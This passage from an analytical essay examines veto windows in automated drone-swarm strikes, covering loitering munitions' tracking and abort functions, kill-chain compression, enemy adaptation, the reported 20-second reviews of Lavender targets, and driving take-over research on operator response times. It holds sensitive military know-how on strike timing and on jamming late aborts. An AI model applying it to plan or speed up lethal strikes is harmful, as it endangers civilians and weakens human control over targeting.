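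Some weapons can track a target themselves. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) surveyed 24 loitering munitions, which are expendable drones that circle over an area before diving into a target. The American company AeroVironment markets its Switchblade munitions as able to track a designated moving target without the operator redirecting them. The Polish Warmate has an attack mode in which the munition itself tracks the target by video.

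Older precision weapons often cannot do this. Rogers (2006) explains in *Army Tactical Missile System and Fixed-Wing Aircraft Capabilities* that GPS-guided weapons fly "blindly" to coordinates they receive before launch or release, so they have great difficulty hitting moving targets. For such a weapon, the dwell time ends when the vehicle starts moving, even if three drones can still see it. A vehicle that sets off at 15 metres per second as the weapon launches will be 180 metres away when the weapon arrives twelve seconds later.

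Tracking often works only some of the time. If the swarm can follow and later strike a share *p* of the targets that leave, the losses caused by the window fall to 1 − *p* of their original number. In the earlier example, with an average exposure of 30 seconds, a ten-second window lost 16 targets in a hundred. If the swarm recovers four out of five targets that move off, it loses about three. That may be enough to turn a serious loss into a minor one, but *p* depends heavily on the surroundings. A drone can follow a lorry across farmland much more easily than through a wood or a street market.

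When trees or buildings block the view, the swarm may also follow the wrong target, an error that a count of missed targets does not include. For example, a lorry may go under a bridge just before a similar lorry comes out. If the tracking software switches to the second lorry, the operator's judgment about the first no longer applies, and a strike she was right to allow becomes wrongful. After such a break in tracking, the swarm would need to announce the strike again, with a new veto window.

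Watching also takes up drones and battery life. If every pending strike needs one drone to attack and another to watch, a swarm of eight can deal with only four targets at a time. Endurance varies between weapons. Bode and Watts report that the Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars, can stay up for nine hours. The much smaller Spike Firefly can stay up for fifteen minutes, or thirty if its user replaces the warhead with a second battery. A thirty-second window uses one-thirtieth of the armed Firefly's flight time, so it can wait through a few windows but would run out of power after thirty at most.

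### Deciding while the weapon flies

If the attacking drone flies towards the target during the veto window, the operator can cancel the strike until the last abort point, the latest moment at which the drone can still turn away safely. If the flight takes *f* seconds and the last abort point comes *g* seconds before impact, a window of up to *f* − *g* seconds adds no delay. For example, a 30-second flight with a last abort point 3 seconds before impact allows a 27-second window without delaying the strike.

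With a longer window, the drone must slow down or circle near the last abort point until the window closes. Impact then comes *a* + *w* + *g* seconds after detection. The table compares this with a drone that stays where it is until the window closes. The table assumes 5 seconds before the announcement and an average exposure of 120 seconds, with exposures that may end at any moment. The percentages are shares of the strikes that would have succeeded with no window.

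| Veto window | Drone waits for the window to close | Drone flies during the window |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impact at second 35 | Impact at second 35 |
| 10 seconds | Second 45, 8% lost | Second 35, none lost |
| 27 seconds | Second 62, 20% lost | Second 35, none lost |
| 30 seconds | Second 65, 22% lost | Second 38, 2% lost |
| 40 seconds | Second 75, 28% lost | Second 48, 10% lost |

The free seconds exist only because the drone was far away. If the same drone were five seconds from the target, only two seconds of the window would be free. That is no reason to keep drones at a distance, because with a 27-second window the near drone and the far one both hit at second 35. With no window, the near drone could have hit at second 10, so its owner can see that the operator's time adds 25 seconds. The far drone's owner would have waited until second 35 anyway.

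Other slow steps can also leave time for a veto window without delaying the strike. Rogers notes that the Army's ATACMS missile, one of the fastest ways to hit a distant target, may have to wait while controllers clear aircraft out of its path. If that takes a minute, an operator could study the target for most of that minute without delaying the launch. The check delays the launch only if it starts too late or takes too long to finish before everything else is ready.

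The crew may also hear the drone approaching and cut the exposure short, or the enemy may shoot the drone down while it circles. These effects are hard to quantify, but they are good reasons to treat 27 spare seconds as an upper limit.

The last abort point depends partly on how sharply the drone can turn. Suppose it can accelerate sideways at one *g* (the acceleration of gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared). If it starts to turn three seconds before impact, it will miss the original point by about 44 metres. If it starts two seconds before, it will miss by about 20 metres, and if it starts one second before, by about 5. Whether 20 metres is enough depends on the warhead and on who is standing nearby. A larger warhead needs an earlier last abort point, which leaves a shorter free window.

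### Which weapons can abort

Most of the loitering munitions in Bode and Watts's survey have an "abort/wave-off" function, according to advertising or other public descriptions. Bode and Watts describe it as a way to stop the strike if conditions change after a potential target is detected and before someone authorises the attack. This may be weaker than late abort. Read literally, the description covers a decision not to begin the attack, and does not establish that an operator can call back a munition already in its dive.

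The evidence is better for a few individual systems. The manufacturer of the Harop, an Israeli munition with a camera and a two-way data link, says the weapon tracks its target and dives on it, and the operator can abort the attack and try again with the same munition. The evidence for another munition, the Hero-400EC, is stronger because it comes from a test. In The War Zone's *Flying a Suicide Drone From the Back of a Marine Corps UH-1*, a helicopter crew member describes directing the drone to lock onto floating hulks and metal containers, begin its terminal attack and break off before impact. The crew did this several times to show they could control the weapon from the air.

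The US Army has tested similar munitions. The War Zone's *Secretive Army Suicide Drone Smashed Mock Air Defenses During Advanced War Games* explains that an operator who sees through the weapon's camera until impact can adjust its course very late, and can steer it away if bystanders appear. It lists the Israeli Spike NLOS missile as another weapon with this type of control. The article describes what the control system allows but doesn't estimate how often an operator would notice bystanders in time.

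The Harpy and the Taiwanese Chien Hsiang, which both home in on radar signals, can abort an attack without human action. If the radar crew switches the radar off, the munition can break off and go back to circling. This may prevent a strike on a place the munition can no longer locate, but it does not protect against a mistaken choice of target, because the attack continues if the wrong radar keeps transmitting.

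Public descriptions rarely distinguish between beginning an abort and completing it safely. The system-by-system entries behind the survey, published in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023), have headings for range, endurance, warhead and human control over targeting, but none for the last abort point or the delay in the data link. Without those two figures, nobody outside the manufacturer or the military can work out how much of a flight is available for a veto. According to the survey, manufacturers may also exaggerate what their weapons do, and the rules under which militaries operate them are mostly unknown.

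### Jamming, link delay and somewhere to go

A veto during flight is delayed by the radio link. If the picture reaches the operator one second late and her command takes another second to reach the drone, the 27 free seconds become 25. The delay in the picture matters more as the drone gets closer. At 50 metres per second, a one-second delay means the drone is 50 metres nearer to the target than her screen shows. An operator who thinks she has four seconds before impact has three, and her command arrives with two left, after the drone has passed its last abort point.

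An enemy can prevent a late abort by jamming only the last few seconds. Bode and Watts note that small munitions such as the Switchblade and the Turkish Kargu-2 use a line-of-sight control link. Buildings or a ridge may therefore cut the link as the drone descends, even without jamming. As with a window that expires under jamming, the designer has to choose in advance whether the drone carries on when no one can veto the strike or turns away.

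More autonomy does not settle this choice. AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, whom Bode and Watts quote, says it will make the company's munitions less vulnerable to electronic countermeasures. A drone that recognises and follows its target without a link can finish an attack under jamming, but it still cannot receive a cancellation. One possible compromise is to let the drone pass the last abort point only if it has heard from the control station within the previous second or so. That would protect the veto until the final dive, but jamming would prevent some strikes that a more autonomous weapon would have completed.

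A drone that aborts also needs somewhere to go. The Harop can return for another attempt if it has enough height and fuel to climb away. LOCAAS was to destroy itself if it found no target, so that the enemy could not recover its technology. Self-destruction is reasonable over empty desert, but over a town the falling fragments could injure people. Manufacturers now advertise several loitering munitions for use in cities, including the Spike Firefly and the larger Hero-120.

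The Firefly can hover, so it could stop in front of a target and back away. Drones with rotors tend to carry less than winged ones and fly more slowly, which delays the strike, but because they can stop, they may be able to abort much later. To abort a steep dive, a winged munition has to pull up or hit something else. The operator has no time to look for an empty field in the last few seconds, so someone has to choose one before the attack begins, and the drone has to be able to find it. Many loitering munitions navigate by satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or falsify. If a drone has no reliable position when it turns away from a lorry in a village, its warhead may hit the house behind the lorry.

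## Why short exposures push veto windows down

A veto window of ten or twenty seconds causes few missed strikes against targets that stay exposed for minutes, and it may cause none if the drone flies towards the target while the operator decides. Militaries still have reasons to keep shortening it. As software speeds up the rest of the kill chain, the operator becomes the slowest part. Militaries also record missed targets more reliably than mistaken strikes, and an enemy can respond to faster strikes by hiding sooner.

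### The operator's growing share

Suppose a kill chain takes ten minutes, including a 20-second veto window, which is about 3 per cent of the total. Speeding up the other steps by a tenth would save 58 seconds, nearly three times what removing the window would save. If machines then cut the whole chain to one minute but the window stays at 20 seconds, it takes up a third of the total. Speeding up the other steps by a tenth would now save four seconds, while removing the window would save 20.

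| Whole kill chain | All other steps | Share taken by a 20-second window |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 580 seconds | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 280 seconds | 7% |
| 2 minutes | 100 seconds | 17% |
| 1 minute | 40 seconds | 33% |
| 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 67% |

The window's share of the chain's total time is a poor guide to how many strikes it loses, because the target has not changed. If exposures average ten minutes and may end at any moment, the ten-minute chain hits 368 of 1,000 targets with the window and 380 without it. The one-minute chain hits 905 with the window and 936 without it. In both cases the window prevents about 3 per cent of the strikes that would otherwise succeed. Speeding up the other steps has added 537 hits, and removing the window would add only 31 more. But a manager who looks for the slowest remaining step will find that it is the operator's veto window.

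### From ten minutes to ninety seconds

By 2003 the US Air Force had turned General Jumper's demand for faster strikes into a goal of hitting mobile targets in under ten minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003). The Air Force divided the chain into six stages (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess) and looked for ways to save time in each stage and in the handovers between them.

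Most of the early time savings had little to do with human judgment. Major General Daniel Leaf compared two training flights from shortly after the 1999 Kosovo war. In one, a controller talked British Harrier pilots from landmark to landmark, and they took about ten minutes to find their target. In the other, F-16 pilots received the target's location and description over a basic data link, and found and attacked it in less than a minute. Two flights are weak evidence, but the difference of about nine minutes equals 27 veto windows of twenty seconds each.

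Approval was also slow. During the Kosovo war, more than a dozen nations voted on possible targets, and approving each one took 14 days on average. Leaf wanted commanders to settle the rules before take-off and cut time that was "administrative in nature". He expected automatic data transfer to free people for more important work, so at this stage faster machines seemed likely to give the human more time.

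Leaf also pointed out that no data link could produce a nine-minute kill chain if the aircraft was twenty minutes away. That was one reason Jumper wanted to arm the Predator, a surveillance drone that could already be overhead when a target appeared. Having the weapon in place and moving the data automatically left fewer slow steps other than those people performed.

Software has since begun to speed up those too. In the summer of 2025 the US Air Force ran DASH-2, a two-week experiment in matching aircraft and weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that software produced options in roughly eight seconds, compared with 16 minutes for human teams. If a person needs one minute to check the result, that minute is 6 per cent of the total time with a human team and 88 per cent with software.

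The software also gave people more to check, producing ten options to the human team's three. Some would not have worked. Claude gave the example of a plan that paired an infrared weapon with a target without allowing for cloud, and he expected people to have to check such plans for the foreseeable future. At 20 seconds each, ten options take 200 seconds to review and three take 60. DASH-2 did not test whether people could identify targets faster, so it does not support giving them less time to do it.

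Official strategy favours speed in general terms. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy lists "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a desired outcome, and its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Doctrine for the person who must decide is less developed. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI, with thirty of those seconds for the legal officer. The article argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for such a decision.

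In that scenario, allied analysts have already studied the target's routine for sixteen hours. The target may be about to leave, but the article gives no dwell time and no reason for a deadline of ninety seconds rather than three minutes. Such a deadline can become a fixed part of planning without anyone checking it against how long the target will stay.

### Misses are easier to count than mistakes

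If a launcher drives away three seconds before impact, the drone films an empty road. Staff can compare the video with the log and see that the drone would have hit the launcher if the window had been four seconds shorter. If the launcher fires the next day, the consequences of the miss are obvious.

Tracing a wrongful strike to a short veto window is harder. Investigators have to show that the target was wrong, though the strike may have destroyed the evidence, and that the operator would have noticed the error with more time. The operator herself may not know whether ten more seconds would have changed her decision.

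Suppose a military cuts its veto window from 20 seconds to 10 and then announces 1,000 strikes. It gains 30 hits and records all of them. It also makes ten more wrongful strikes, but investigators identify only two. The records show fifteen extra hits for each extra error, while the true figure is three. A commander who relies on those records in good faith has reason to cut the window again.

Records of missed targets can also be wrong. A lorry that leaves before anyone identifies it may be recorded as a missed launcher. Most of the roughly one hundred launchers that aircrews reported striking in 1991 were decoys or something else, and there is little reason to think crews were more accurate about the targets that escaped.

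Recent American practice gives some reason to worry that mistaken strikes go unidentified. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war on Iran. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days, and *Testing the Limits* describes a gap between the harm that occurs and the harm the Pentagon acknowledges. In 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from roughly 40 people to nine. These figures don't show that hurried review caused any particular death, since a strike on a correctly identified target can also kill civilians. But with fewer specialists in civilian harm, the Pentagon is less likely to find out which strikes were mistakes.

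Even work meant to protect civilians can be judged by its speed. Shoker and Dorsey report the Pentagon's claim that new tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, but they object that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy.

### How opponents respond to faster strikes

The enemy partly controls dwell time. After precision weapons made anything in the open vulnerable, Serbian crews hid tanks under trees and Taliban fighters used caves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An attacker who measures dwell time, builds a faster weapon and assumes that dwell time will stay the same ignores the enemy's response.

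Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, includes that response. The RAND study *A Simple Game-Theoretic Approach to Suppression of Enemy Defenses* (Mesic and Hamilton, 2004) treats combat over time-critical targets as a game between two players who each choose a strategy. Mesic and Hamilton ask how an intelligent opponent is likely to react to different levels of threat, and what capability would push that opponent towards the behaviour the attacker wants. They consider it a worthy goal in itself to paralyse the enemy, so that it decides not to launch missiles or move vehicles. They also discuss conflicts in which the two sides measure success differently or expect the fighting to last for different lengths of time. The expected length could matter for exposure, because a crew that expects a long war has more reason to preserve its launcher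 than one that expects to fight for a single day.

In an invented example, a rocket crew chooses how long to stay at its launch site. It fires one rocket every five seconds, starting at second 0, when a swarm detects it. The strike arrives at second 40, including a 20-second veto window. The crew knows this and leaves just before then, after firing eight rockets. If the attacker halves the veto window to 10 seconds, the strike arrives at second 30, and the crew leaves just before then, after firing six. The attacker still hits nothing, but two fewer rockets land on the crew's targets. Counting only destroyed launchers would miss this benefit of a faster strike.

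Crews leave at different times. Suppose their departures are spread evenly between seconds 30 and 40. With a 20-second window the strike hits none of them, with 15 seconds it hits half, and with 10 seconds it hits them all. After some losses the crews learn to leave between seconds 20 and 30, and the hit rate falls back to zero. The same reasoning now supports removing the remaining ten seconds of the window. If the crews then adapt by leaving between seconds 10 and 20, the strike misses them all again, and there is no veto window left to shorten.

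Vehicle crews adjust to the previous strike time, so at every stage the attacker's video shows vehicles leaving moments before impact, and a few seconds appear decisive.

Opponents do not always shorten their exposure, however. Shim and Atkinson (2018), in *An Analysis of Artillery Shoot-and-Scoot Tactics*, model a gun crew that must destroy a target before a deadline while enemy guns fire back. Staying put makes the crew's fire faster and more accurate. Moving protects the crew but uses up time. In the simplest case, a crew that stays succeeds with probability

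α / (α + β + γ),

and one that leaves after every first shot succeeds with probability

δ*p* / (γ + δ*p*).

Here α is the rate at which a crew that stays would destroy its target, β is the rate at which return fire would destroy the gun, γ is the rate at which the deadline arrives, and δ is the rate at which the crew completes a move. *p* is the chance that the first shot after a move hits.

In an invented example, a crew that stays takes ten minutes on average to hit its target, a move takes five minutes, the deadline is an hour away on average, and *p* is 10 per cent. If return fire takes an average of 30 minutes to destroy the gun, staying succeeds 67 per cent of the time and moving 55 per cent, so the crew stays. If return fire takes only five minutes, staying succeeds 32 per cent of the time and moving still succeeds 55 per cent, so the crew leaves each position after its first shot.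 The crew's best choice switches when return fire takes 15 minutes. A modest improvement in return fire near that point can therefore shorten exposure abruptly, while the same improvement elsewhere may change nothing.

The model assumes that a gun is safe while it moves, which is often untrue if a drone can follow it. Crews can also shorten their exposure only so far, since they cannot launch a missile in less time than it takes to raise it. When they reach that limit, they may turn to decoys, better cover or jamming. The historical evidence is of changes measured in minutes, such as Iraqi crews cutting their set-up time. No public evidence shows crews reacting to a cut of five or ten seconds in a veto window, and survivors of a strike would seldom know how long the window was.

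### The reports of twenty seconds per target

The best-known figure for how long people review AI-generated targets is 20 seconds, from reporting on Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on the Israeli military's use of a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Cove summarises the claim as personnel approving Lavender's recommendations after twenty seconds' consideration. Shoker and Dorsey write that some soldiers reportedly had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. Only the second version describes 20 seconds as a limit, so it is unclear whether people had to decide that quickly or usually chose to.

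The Israeli military disputes the account. It acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. According to The Cove, the military said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and called the figures "baseless in fact".

Even if the 20-second figure is accurate, the officers used that time to approve recommendations rather than veto them, so a recommendation stayed unapproved if an officer did not respond. The reports therefore give no precedent for a 20-second veto window, and they do not show that anyone can reliably recognise a wrong target in that time.

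Short dwell times may not explain the short reviews either. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 3,080 hours at five minutes each. Twenty reviewers could finish the five-minute reviews in roughly four working weeks. If the reported numbers are right, a long list and too few reviewers could have led to 20-second reviews even if everyone on the list had stayed in one place for a month.

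The +972 article entered the record of a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. The commission, a human rights body of the US House of Representatives, lists the hearing's witnesses and documents in its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Oliverio reports that one witness, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm, and said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

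She compares whole decisions and does not measure how long anyone examined a target, but her objection applies to management by consent as much as to a veto window.

### Whether the window has to be short

Striking quickly can also protect people. In 1991 Iraqi crews fired 40 missiles at Israel while coalition aircraft flew more than 4,700 sorties against the launchers. According to Marzolf, postwar intelligence found no proof that the sorties had destroyed any launchers. People within range of a launcher that escapes have as strong a claim to protection as the bystanders around it, and a commander who allows a longer review is accountable to both groups.

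A fast strike does not always serve either group, though. Shim and Atkinson describe a 2008 model by Harari in which insurgents fire rockets and then flee. If the government shoots back quickly, its fire is inaccurate and may hit civilians. If it waits to locate the insurgents more precisely, they may be gone. A faster way to find the right location would reduce both kinds of failure.

The same is true of many strikes with a veto window. A short dwell time forces a short window only if the other steps cannot be shortened. Suppose a target stays for 60 seconds, the steps before the announcement take 10, and the flight takes 45. The operator can then have almost five seconds to veto. If the commander stations the drones closer and cuts the flight to 20 seconds, the operator can have almost 30 against the same target.

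Reorganising how forces connect sensors to weapons could save time too. In *New Paths from Sensor to Shooter*, an Australian defence study, Hew (2017) explains that the standard 24-hour targeting cycle works only against slow-moving targets. For fast-moving targets, forces keep sensors and weapons on standby. Hew proposes using faster communications to link any suitable sensor and weapon within seconds. Faster links can also carry video, while slower ones might carry only a spoken report or a dot on a map, so the operator could have better evidence and more time to examine it. Tracking the target and having a reliable way to abort late would ease the time pressure further.

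These remedies are not enough for the few known targets that stay exposed for only seconds, because a drone's speed limits how soon it can reach them. The attacker then has to accept a very short veto window, make the judgment before the target appears, or give up the strike. Because these cases are rare, they are a weak reason to shorten the window on every strike.

Speeding up the other steps does not guarantee the operator a longer window, because a commander can use the ten seconds saved for an earlier impact instead. When exposures may end at any moment, an earlier impact always hits more targets. With an average exposure of ten minutes, each second cut from the window raises the number of hits by about 0.17 per cent, whether the cut is from 20 seconds to 19 or from one second to none. A calculation based only on hits will therefore favour a window of zero, however small the gain, because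 it leaves out the wrong targets that the operator would have stopped.

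## How quickly people respond to an alert

Because a calculation based only on hits always favours a shorter veto window, the case for a longer one depends on what the operator can do with the time. Before she can judge a target, she has to notice the alert, turn to it and find the picture. Psychologists and car researchers have timed similar responses in detail. Their data give a rough idea of how soon an operator could begin to respond, but not of how long the window should be, mainly because people respond faster when they have less time.

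### From a flash of light to a steering wheel

The most basic measure is simple reaction time, the time a person takes to press a button when a signal appears. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 people in New Zealand, who pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's eye flashed on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correction for equipment delays. Detecting the flash took about 131 milliseconds, and the finger movement took the rest.

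These conditions were about as easy as possible. Participants had practised, knew that the next flash would come within two seconds, and had nothing to decide. They still missed about 3 per cent of the flashes, and the people with the fastest averages made more false presses.

Choice reaction time also includes the time taken to make a decision. In an experiment by Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), reported in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, people pressed one button for a target letter and another for letters that differed from it in colour, shape or both, so they had to identify each letter before choosing a button. Decision time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of options, a pattern known as Hick's law. Going from two options to four therefore adds about as much time as going from four to eight. An operator with a veto can only cancel or do nothing,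 so the number of options should hardly slow her down. Her difficulty is identifying the target, for example deciding whether the tubes on a lorry are drainage pipes or rocket launchers.

Drivers face more complicated scenes than a letter on a screen. *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* (de Winter, Stanton and Eisma, 2021) summarises early reviews of braking research, which found that drivers could lift a foot from the accelerator in 0.25 seconds in a stationary test, but took up to 1.65 seconds when the task was demanding and distracting.

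Research on automated cars uses a measure closer to the swarm operator's task, called take-over time. It is the time a person needs to begin acting after the automation asks them to, or after a critical event. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, describe several overlapping processes during this time. The driver looks back at the road, moves hands and feet to the controls, works out what is happening and chooses an action. Researchers usually end the measurement when the driver has turned the wheel by more than two degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. The driver may still be working out what to do at that point.

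Like the swarm operator, the driver may be looking elsewhere while a machine does the work, and has a limited period to respond after an alert. Researchers call that period the time budget, and a veto window is one example. Few public experiments have used actual veto windows, and Cummings and Mitchell's was small, but de Winter and colleagues estimated in 2021 that researchers had published at least 200 take-over experiments.

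### What the driving studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest statistical summary of this work. It covers 129 studies and 4,556 participants, and includes 520 average take-over times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

Two of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues describe show why the range is so wide. In a 2016 experiment by de Winter, Stanton, Price and Mistry, drivers who had to brake when they saw a prominent red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In a 2018 experiment by Politis and colleagues, drivers given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average. A designer could not treat either figure as a fixed human response time and apply it to a different alert.

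Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which makes it easier to isolate causes.

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer rather than shorter time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Some take-over request rather than none | 0.58 seconds faster |
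| Sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone* | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second take-over rather than the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Take-over that the driver could anticipate* | 0.54 seconds faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

Some of these results suggest practical improvements for a swarm's control station. An operator watching another feed would probably notice an alert with a sound sooner than a silent box on the screen. Keeping her hands free would also help. If she noticed the alert 1.4 seconds sooner, she would have 1.4 seconds more of a five-second window to look at the target, and the strike would take no longer.

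Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on take-over times, although older people tend to process information more slowly. They suggest that these times largely reflect how urgently drivers think they need to respond. Caution may lead an older driver to take over promptly even when a younger one, with time to spare, would see no reason to hurry.

### The slow responses behind an average

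A three-second window might not be long enough for most people, even with an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds, because some responses are much slower than the average. The spread of response times also tends to grow as the average rises. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, across the 397 results for which they had both figures. McDonald and colleagues describe the relationship as roughly proportional, so if a harder task doubles the average response time, a designer should expect to double the margin for slow responses too.

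Take-over times are also right-skewed, with most responses clustered near the fast end and a few taking much longer. A driver can be only a second or two faster than average but many seconds slower. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and concludes that designers who rely on averages risk leaving slower drivers too little time.

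One result in their review shows how much the average can hide. Li and colleagues (2018) measured younger drivers who were reading when a visual and audible request told them to take over, with little traffic and no great urgency. The average time was 3.61 seconds and the standard deviation was 1.79 seconds. Those two numbers do not fix the whole distribution, but a reasonable assumption is that it is lognormal, a common right-skewed shape in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. For an average *r* and a standard deviation *s*, the spread of the logarithm is

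σ = √ln(1 + *s*²/*r*²),

and the median, the time by which half the drivers have responded, is

*r* × e^(−σ²/2).

Here σ is about 0.47 and the median response time is 3.23 seconds. About 95 per cent of drivers respond within 7.0 seconds, which is the median multiplied by e^(1.645σ). About 99 per cent respond within 9.6 seconds, for which the multiplier is e^(2.326σ). About 41 per cent take longer than the mean.

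The lognormal assumption passes one rough check. Zhang and colleagues found that averages were about 12 per cent higher than medians in 14 studies that reported both, and the gap in this example is also about 12 per cent. The check provides little evidence about the slowest one per cent, where the true figure could differ considerably from 9.6 seconds.

Li and colleagues also tested older drivers under the same conditions. These drivers averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. The table uses the same calculation to show how many people in each group would not have responded before a window closed.

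| Window | Younger drivers yet to respond | Older drivers yet to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 56% | 76% |
| 5 seconds | 18% | 29% |
| 7 seconds | 5% | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The older drivers took only 0.72 seconds longer on average, but that difference raises the share who would miss a five-second window from 18 to 29 per cent. Under management by exception, each missed response would let a strike go ahead.

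These percentages reflect differences between people as well as variation in each person's responses. Selection and training could remove some slow operators, but even a fast operator sometimes looks away or misreads an alert. A military would need to time each of its operators repeatedly to find out how often they would miss a window.

### People use the time they are given

The table above also assumes that people would respond at the same speed whatever the length of the window. They would probably hurry if they had only three seconds. In Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, a review of earlier experiments accompanies a new one. As Zhang and colleagues report, the review covered 25 studies and gave these averages for the most common time budgets:

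| Time budget | Average take-over time | Time left on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds |

Suppose one designer tests a three-second veto window and finds that people respond in 1.14 seconds on average, while another tests a seven-second window and finds an average of 3.04 seconds. The first can argue that three seconds is plenty, and the second that it is too short. Each designer's data would support the window that the designer had already chosen, so a response time measured under one window cannot independently justify that window.

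The averages come from different studies, so some of the difference may be due to the traffic, the alerts or the drivers' other tasks. But the pattern also appears in larger analyses. McDonald and colleagues found that take-over time rose by about 0.27 seconds with each extra second of budget, for budgets from 3 to 30 seconds. They cite an analysis by Gold and colleagues in which the increase was 0.33 seconds, for budgets between 5 and 7.8 seconds.

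If the 0.27-second figure holds, cutting a time budget from ten seconds to six makes the average response about 1.1 seconds faster but leaves about 2.9 fewer seconds after the response. Reporting only the average response time would make the cut look like an improvement.

Single experiments are less consistent. In Wu and colleagues (2024), one of the studies Liang and colleagues review, the average response time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 with eleven seconds, then fell to 3.08 with fifteen. Huang and Pitts (2022) found almost no difference between budgets of four and seven seconds. Extra time probably has little effect when the task is simple and the driver can see at once what to do.

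Response times can vary much more when there is no deadline. In Eriksson and Stanton's own experiment, 26 people in a simulator either read a newspaper or monitored the car, then took back control when prompted, with no emergency requiring a quick response. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Stanton argued that designers should accommodate the full range of response times instead of the average or median.

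A driver who takes 25.7 seconds without a deadline could presumably act sooner in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues draw on the psychologist Heikki Summala's distinction between a driver's ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. With more time, drivers check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over, which slows the response but may also improve it.

McDonald and colleagues report that giving drivers less time to respond led to harder braking and swerving, closer approaches to other vehicles and more crashes. An operator with a short veto window might likewise press the button sooner but skip a second look at the picture. A study that measured only response times would record a fast response in both cases, but not whether the decision was sound.

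Averages can also leave out people who fail to respond. Zhang and colleagues point out that a driver who does not react before a collision has no take-over time, so the published average excludes that driver. Suppose ten people have a five-second window, eight respond after an average of three seconds, and two do not respond in time. The two missing responses are censored, like the launcher exposures that a strike cuts short. The reported average is three seconds, but if those two people would have responded at eight seconds, the average for all ten would have been four.

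De Winter and colleagues, two of whom had worked on take-over studies for years, argue that time budgets of five to seven seconds are common because they are convenient for researchers, not because evidence shows that drivers need that long. That much time makes the task exciting but lets most participants complete it. With less time, too many would crash and leave unusable data, and with more, their responses would vary too much to compare easily. A designer who cites the many studies with a seven-second budget to support a seven-second window may therefore be relying on a choice that made the experiments easier to run.

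### When a time budget is too long

Liang and colleagues treat a time budget as the sum of two parts:

time budget = take-over time + buffer.

The buffer allows for errors in predicting the take-over time and reduces the pressure on the driver. In the experiments where it could be calculated, the average buffer was 6.00 seconds and the average take-over time was 2.65 seconds. Together they make the recommended budget more than three times as long as the average response. The same approach would rule out setting a veto window *w* just above an average response time of two or three seconds.

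The six-second buffer is not a reliable constant, though. Liang and colleagues list eleven experiments whose recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommendation was at least as long as the longest budget tested. An experiment that compares four seconds with seven can show that seven is better, but not whether ten would be better than seven. The researchers also used different measures of success. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds for safety and efficiency, and accepted ten seconds. Yin and Pan (2020) found that older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

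More time does not always help. Liang and colleagues propose an inverted-U curve: results improve as the time budget grows beyond what a driver needs, reach a peak and then gradually get worse. They based the curve on the literature and did not fit it to data, so it does not show where the peak is. Safety mostly levels off after the peak. The decline comes mainly from inefficiency and discomfort, although drivers may also ignore a very early request because they take it for a false alarm.

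The risk that people ignore early requests could also apply to swarm operators. An operator who sees a 60-second countdown may finish another task first, as the drivers in Politis and colleagues' experiment perhaps did. If she then forgets the countdown, the extra time has made things worse. A driver's discomfort is a poor reason to shorten a veto window. The stronger reason is that a long window can lead to missed targets, which driving studies do not measure.

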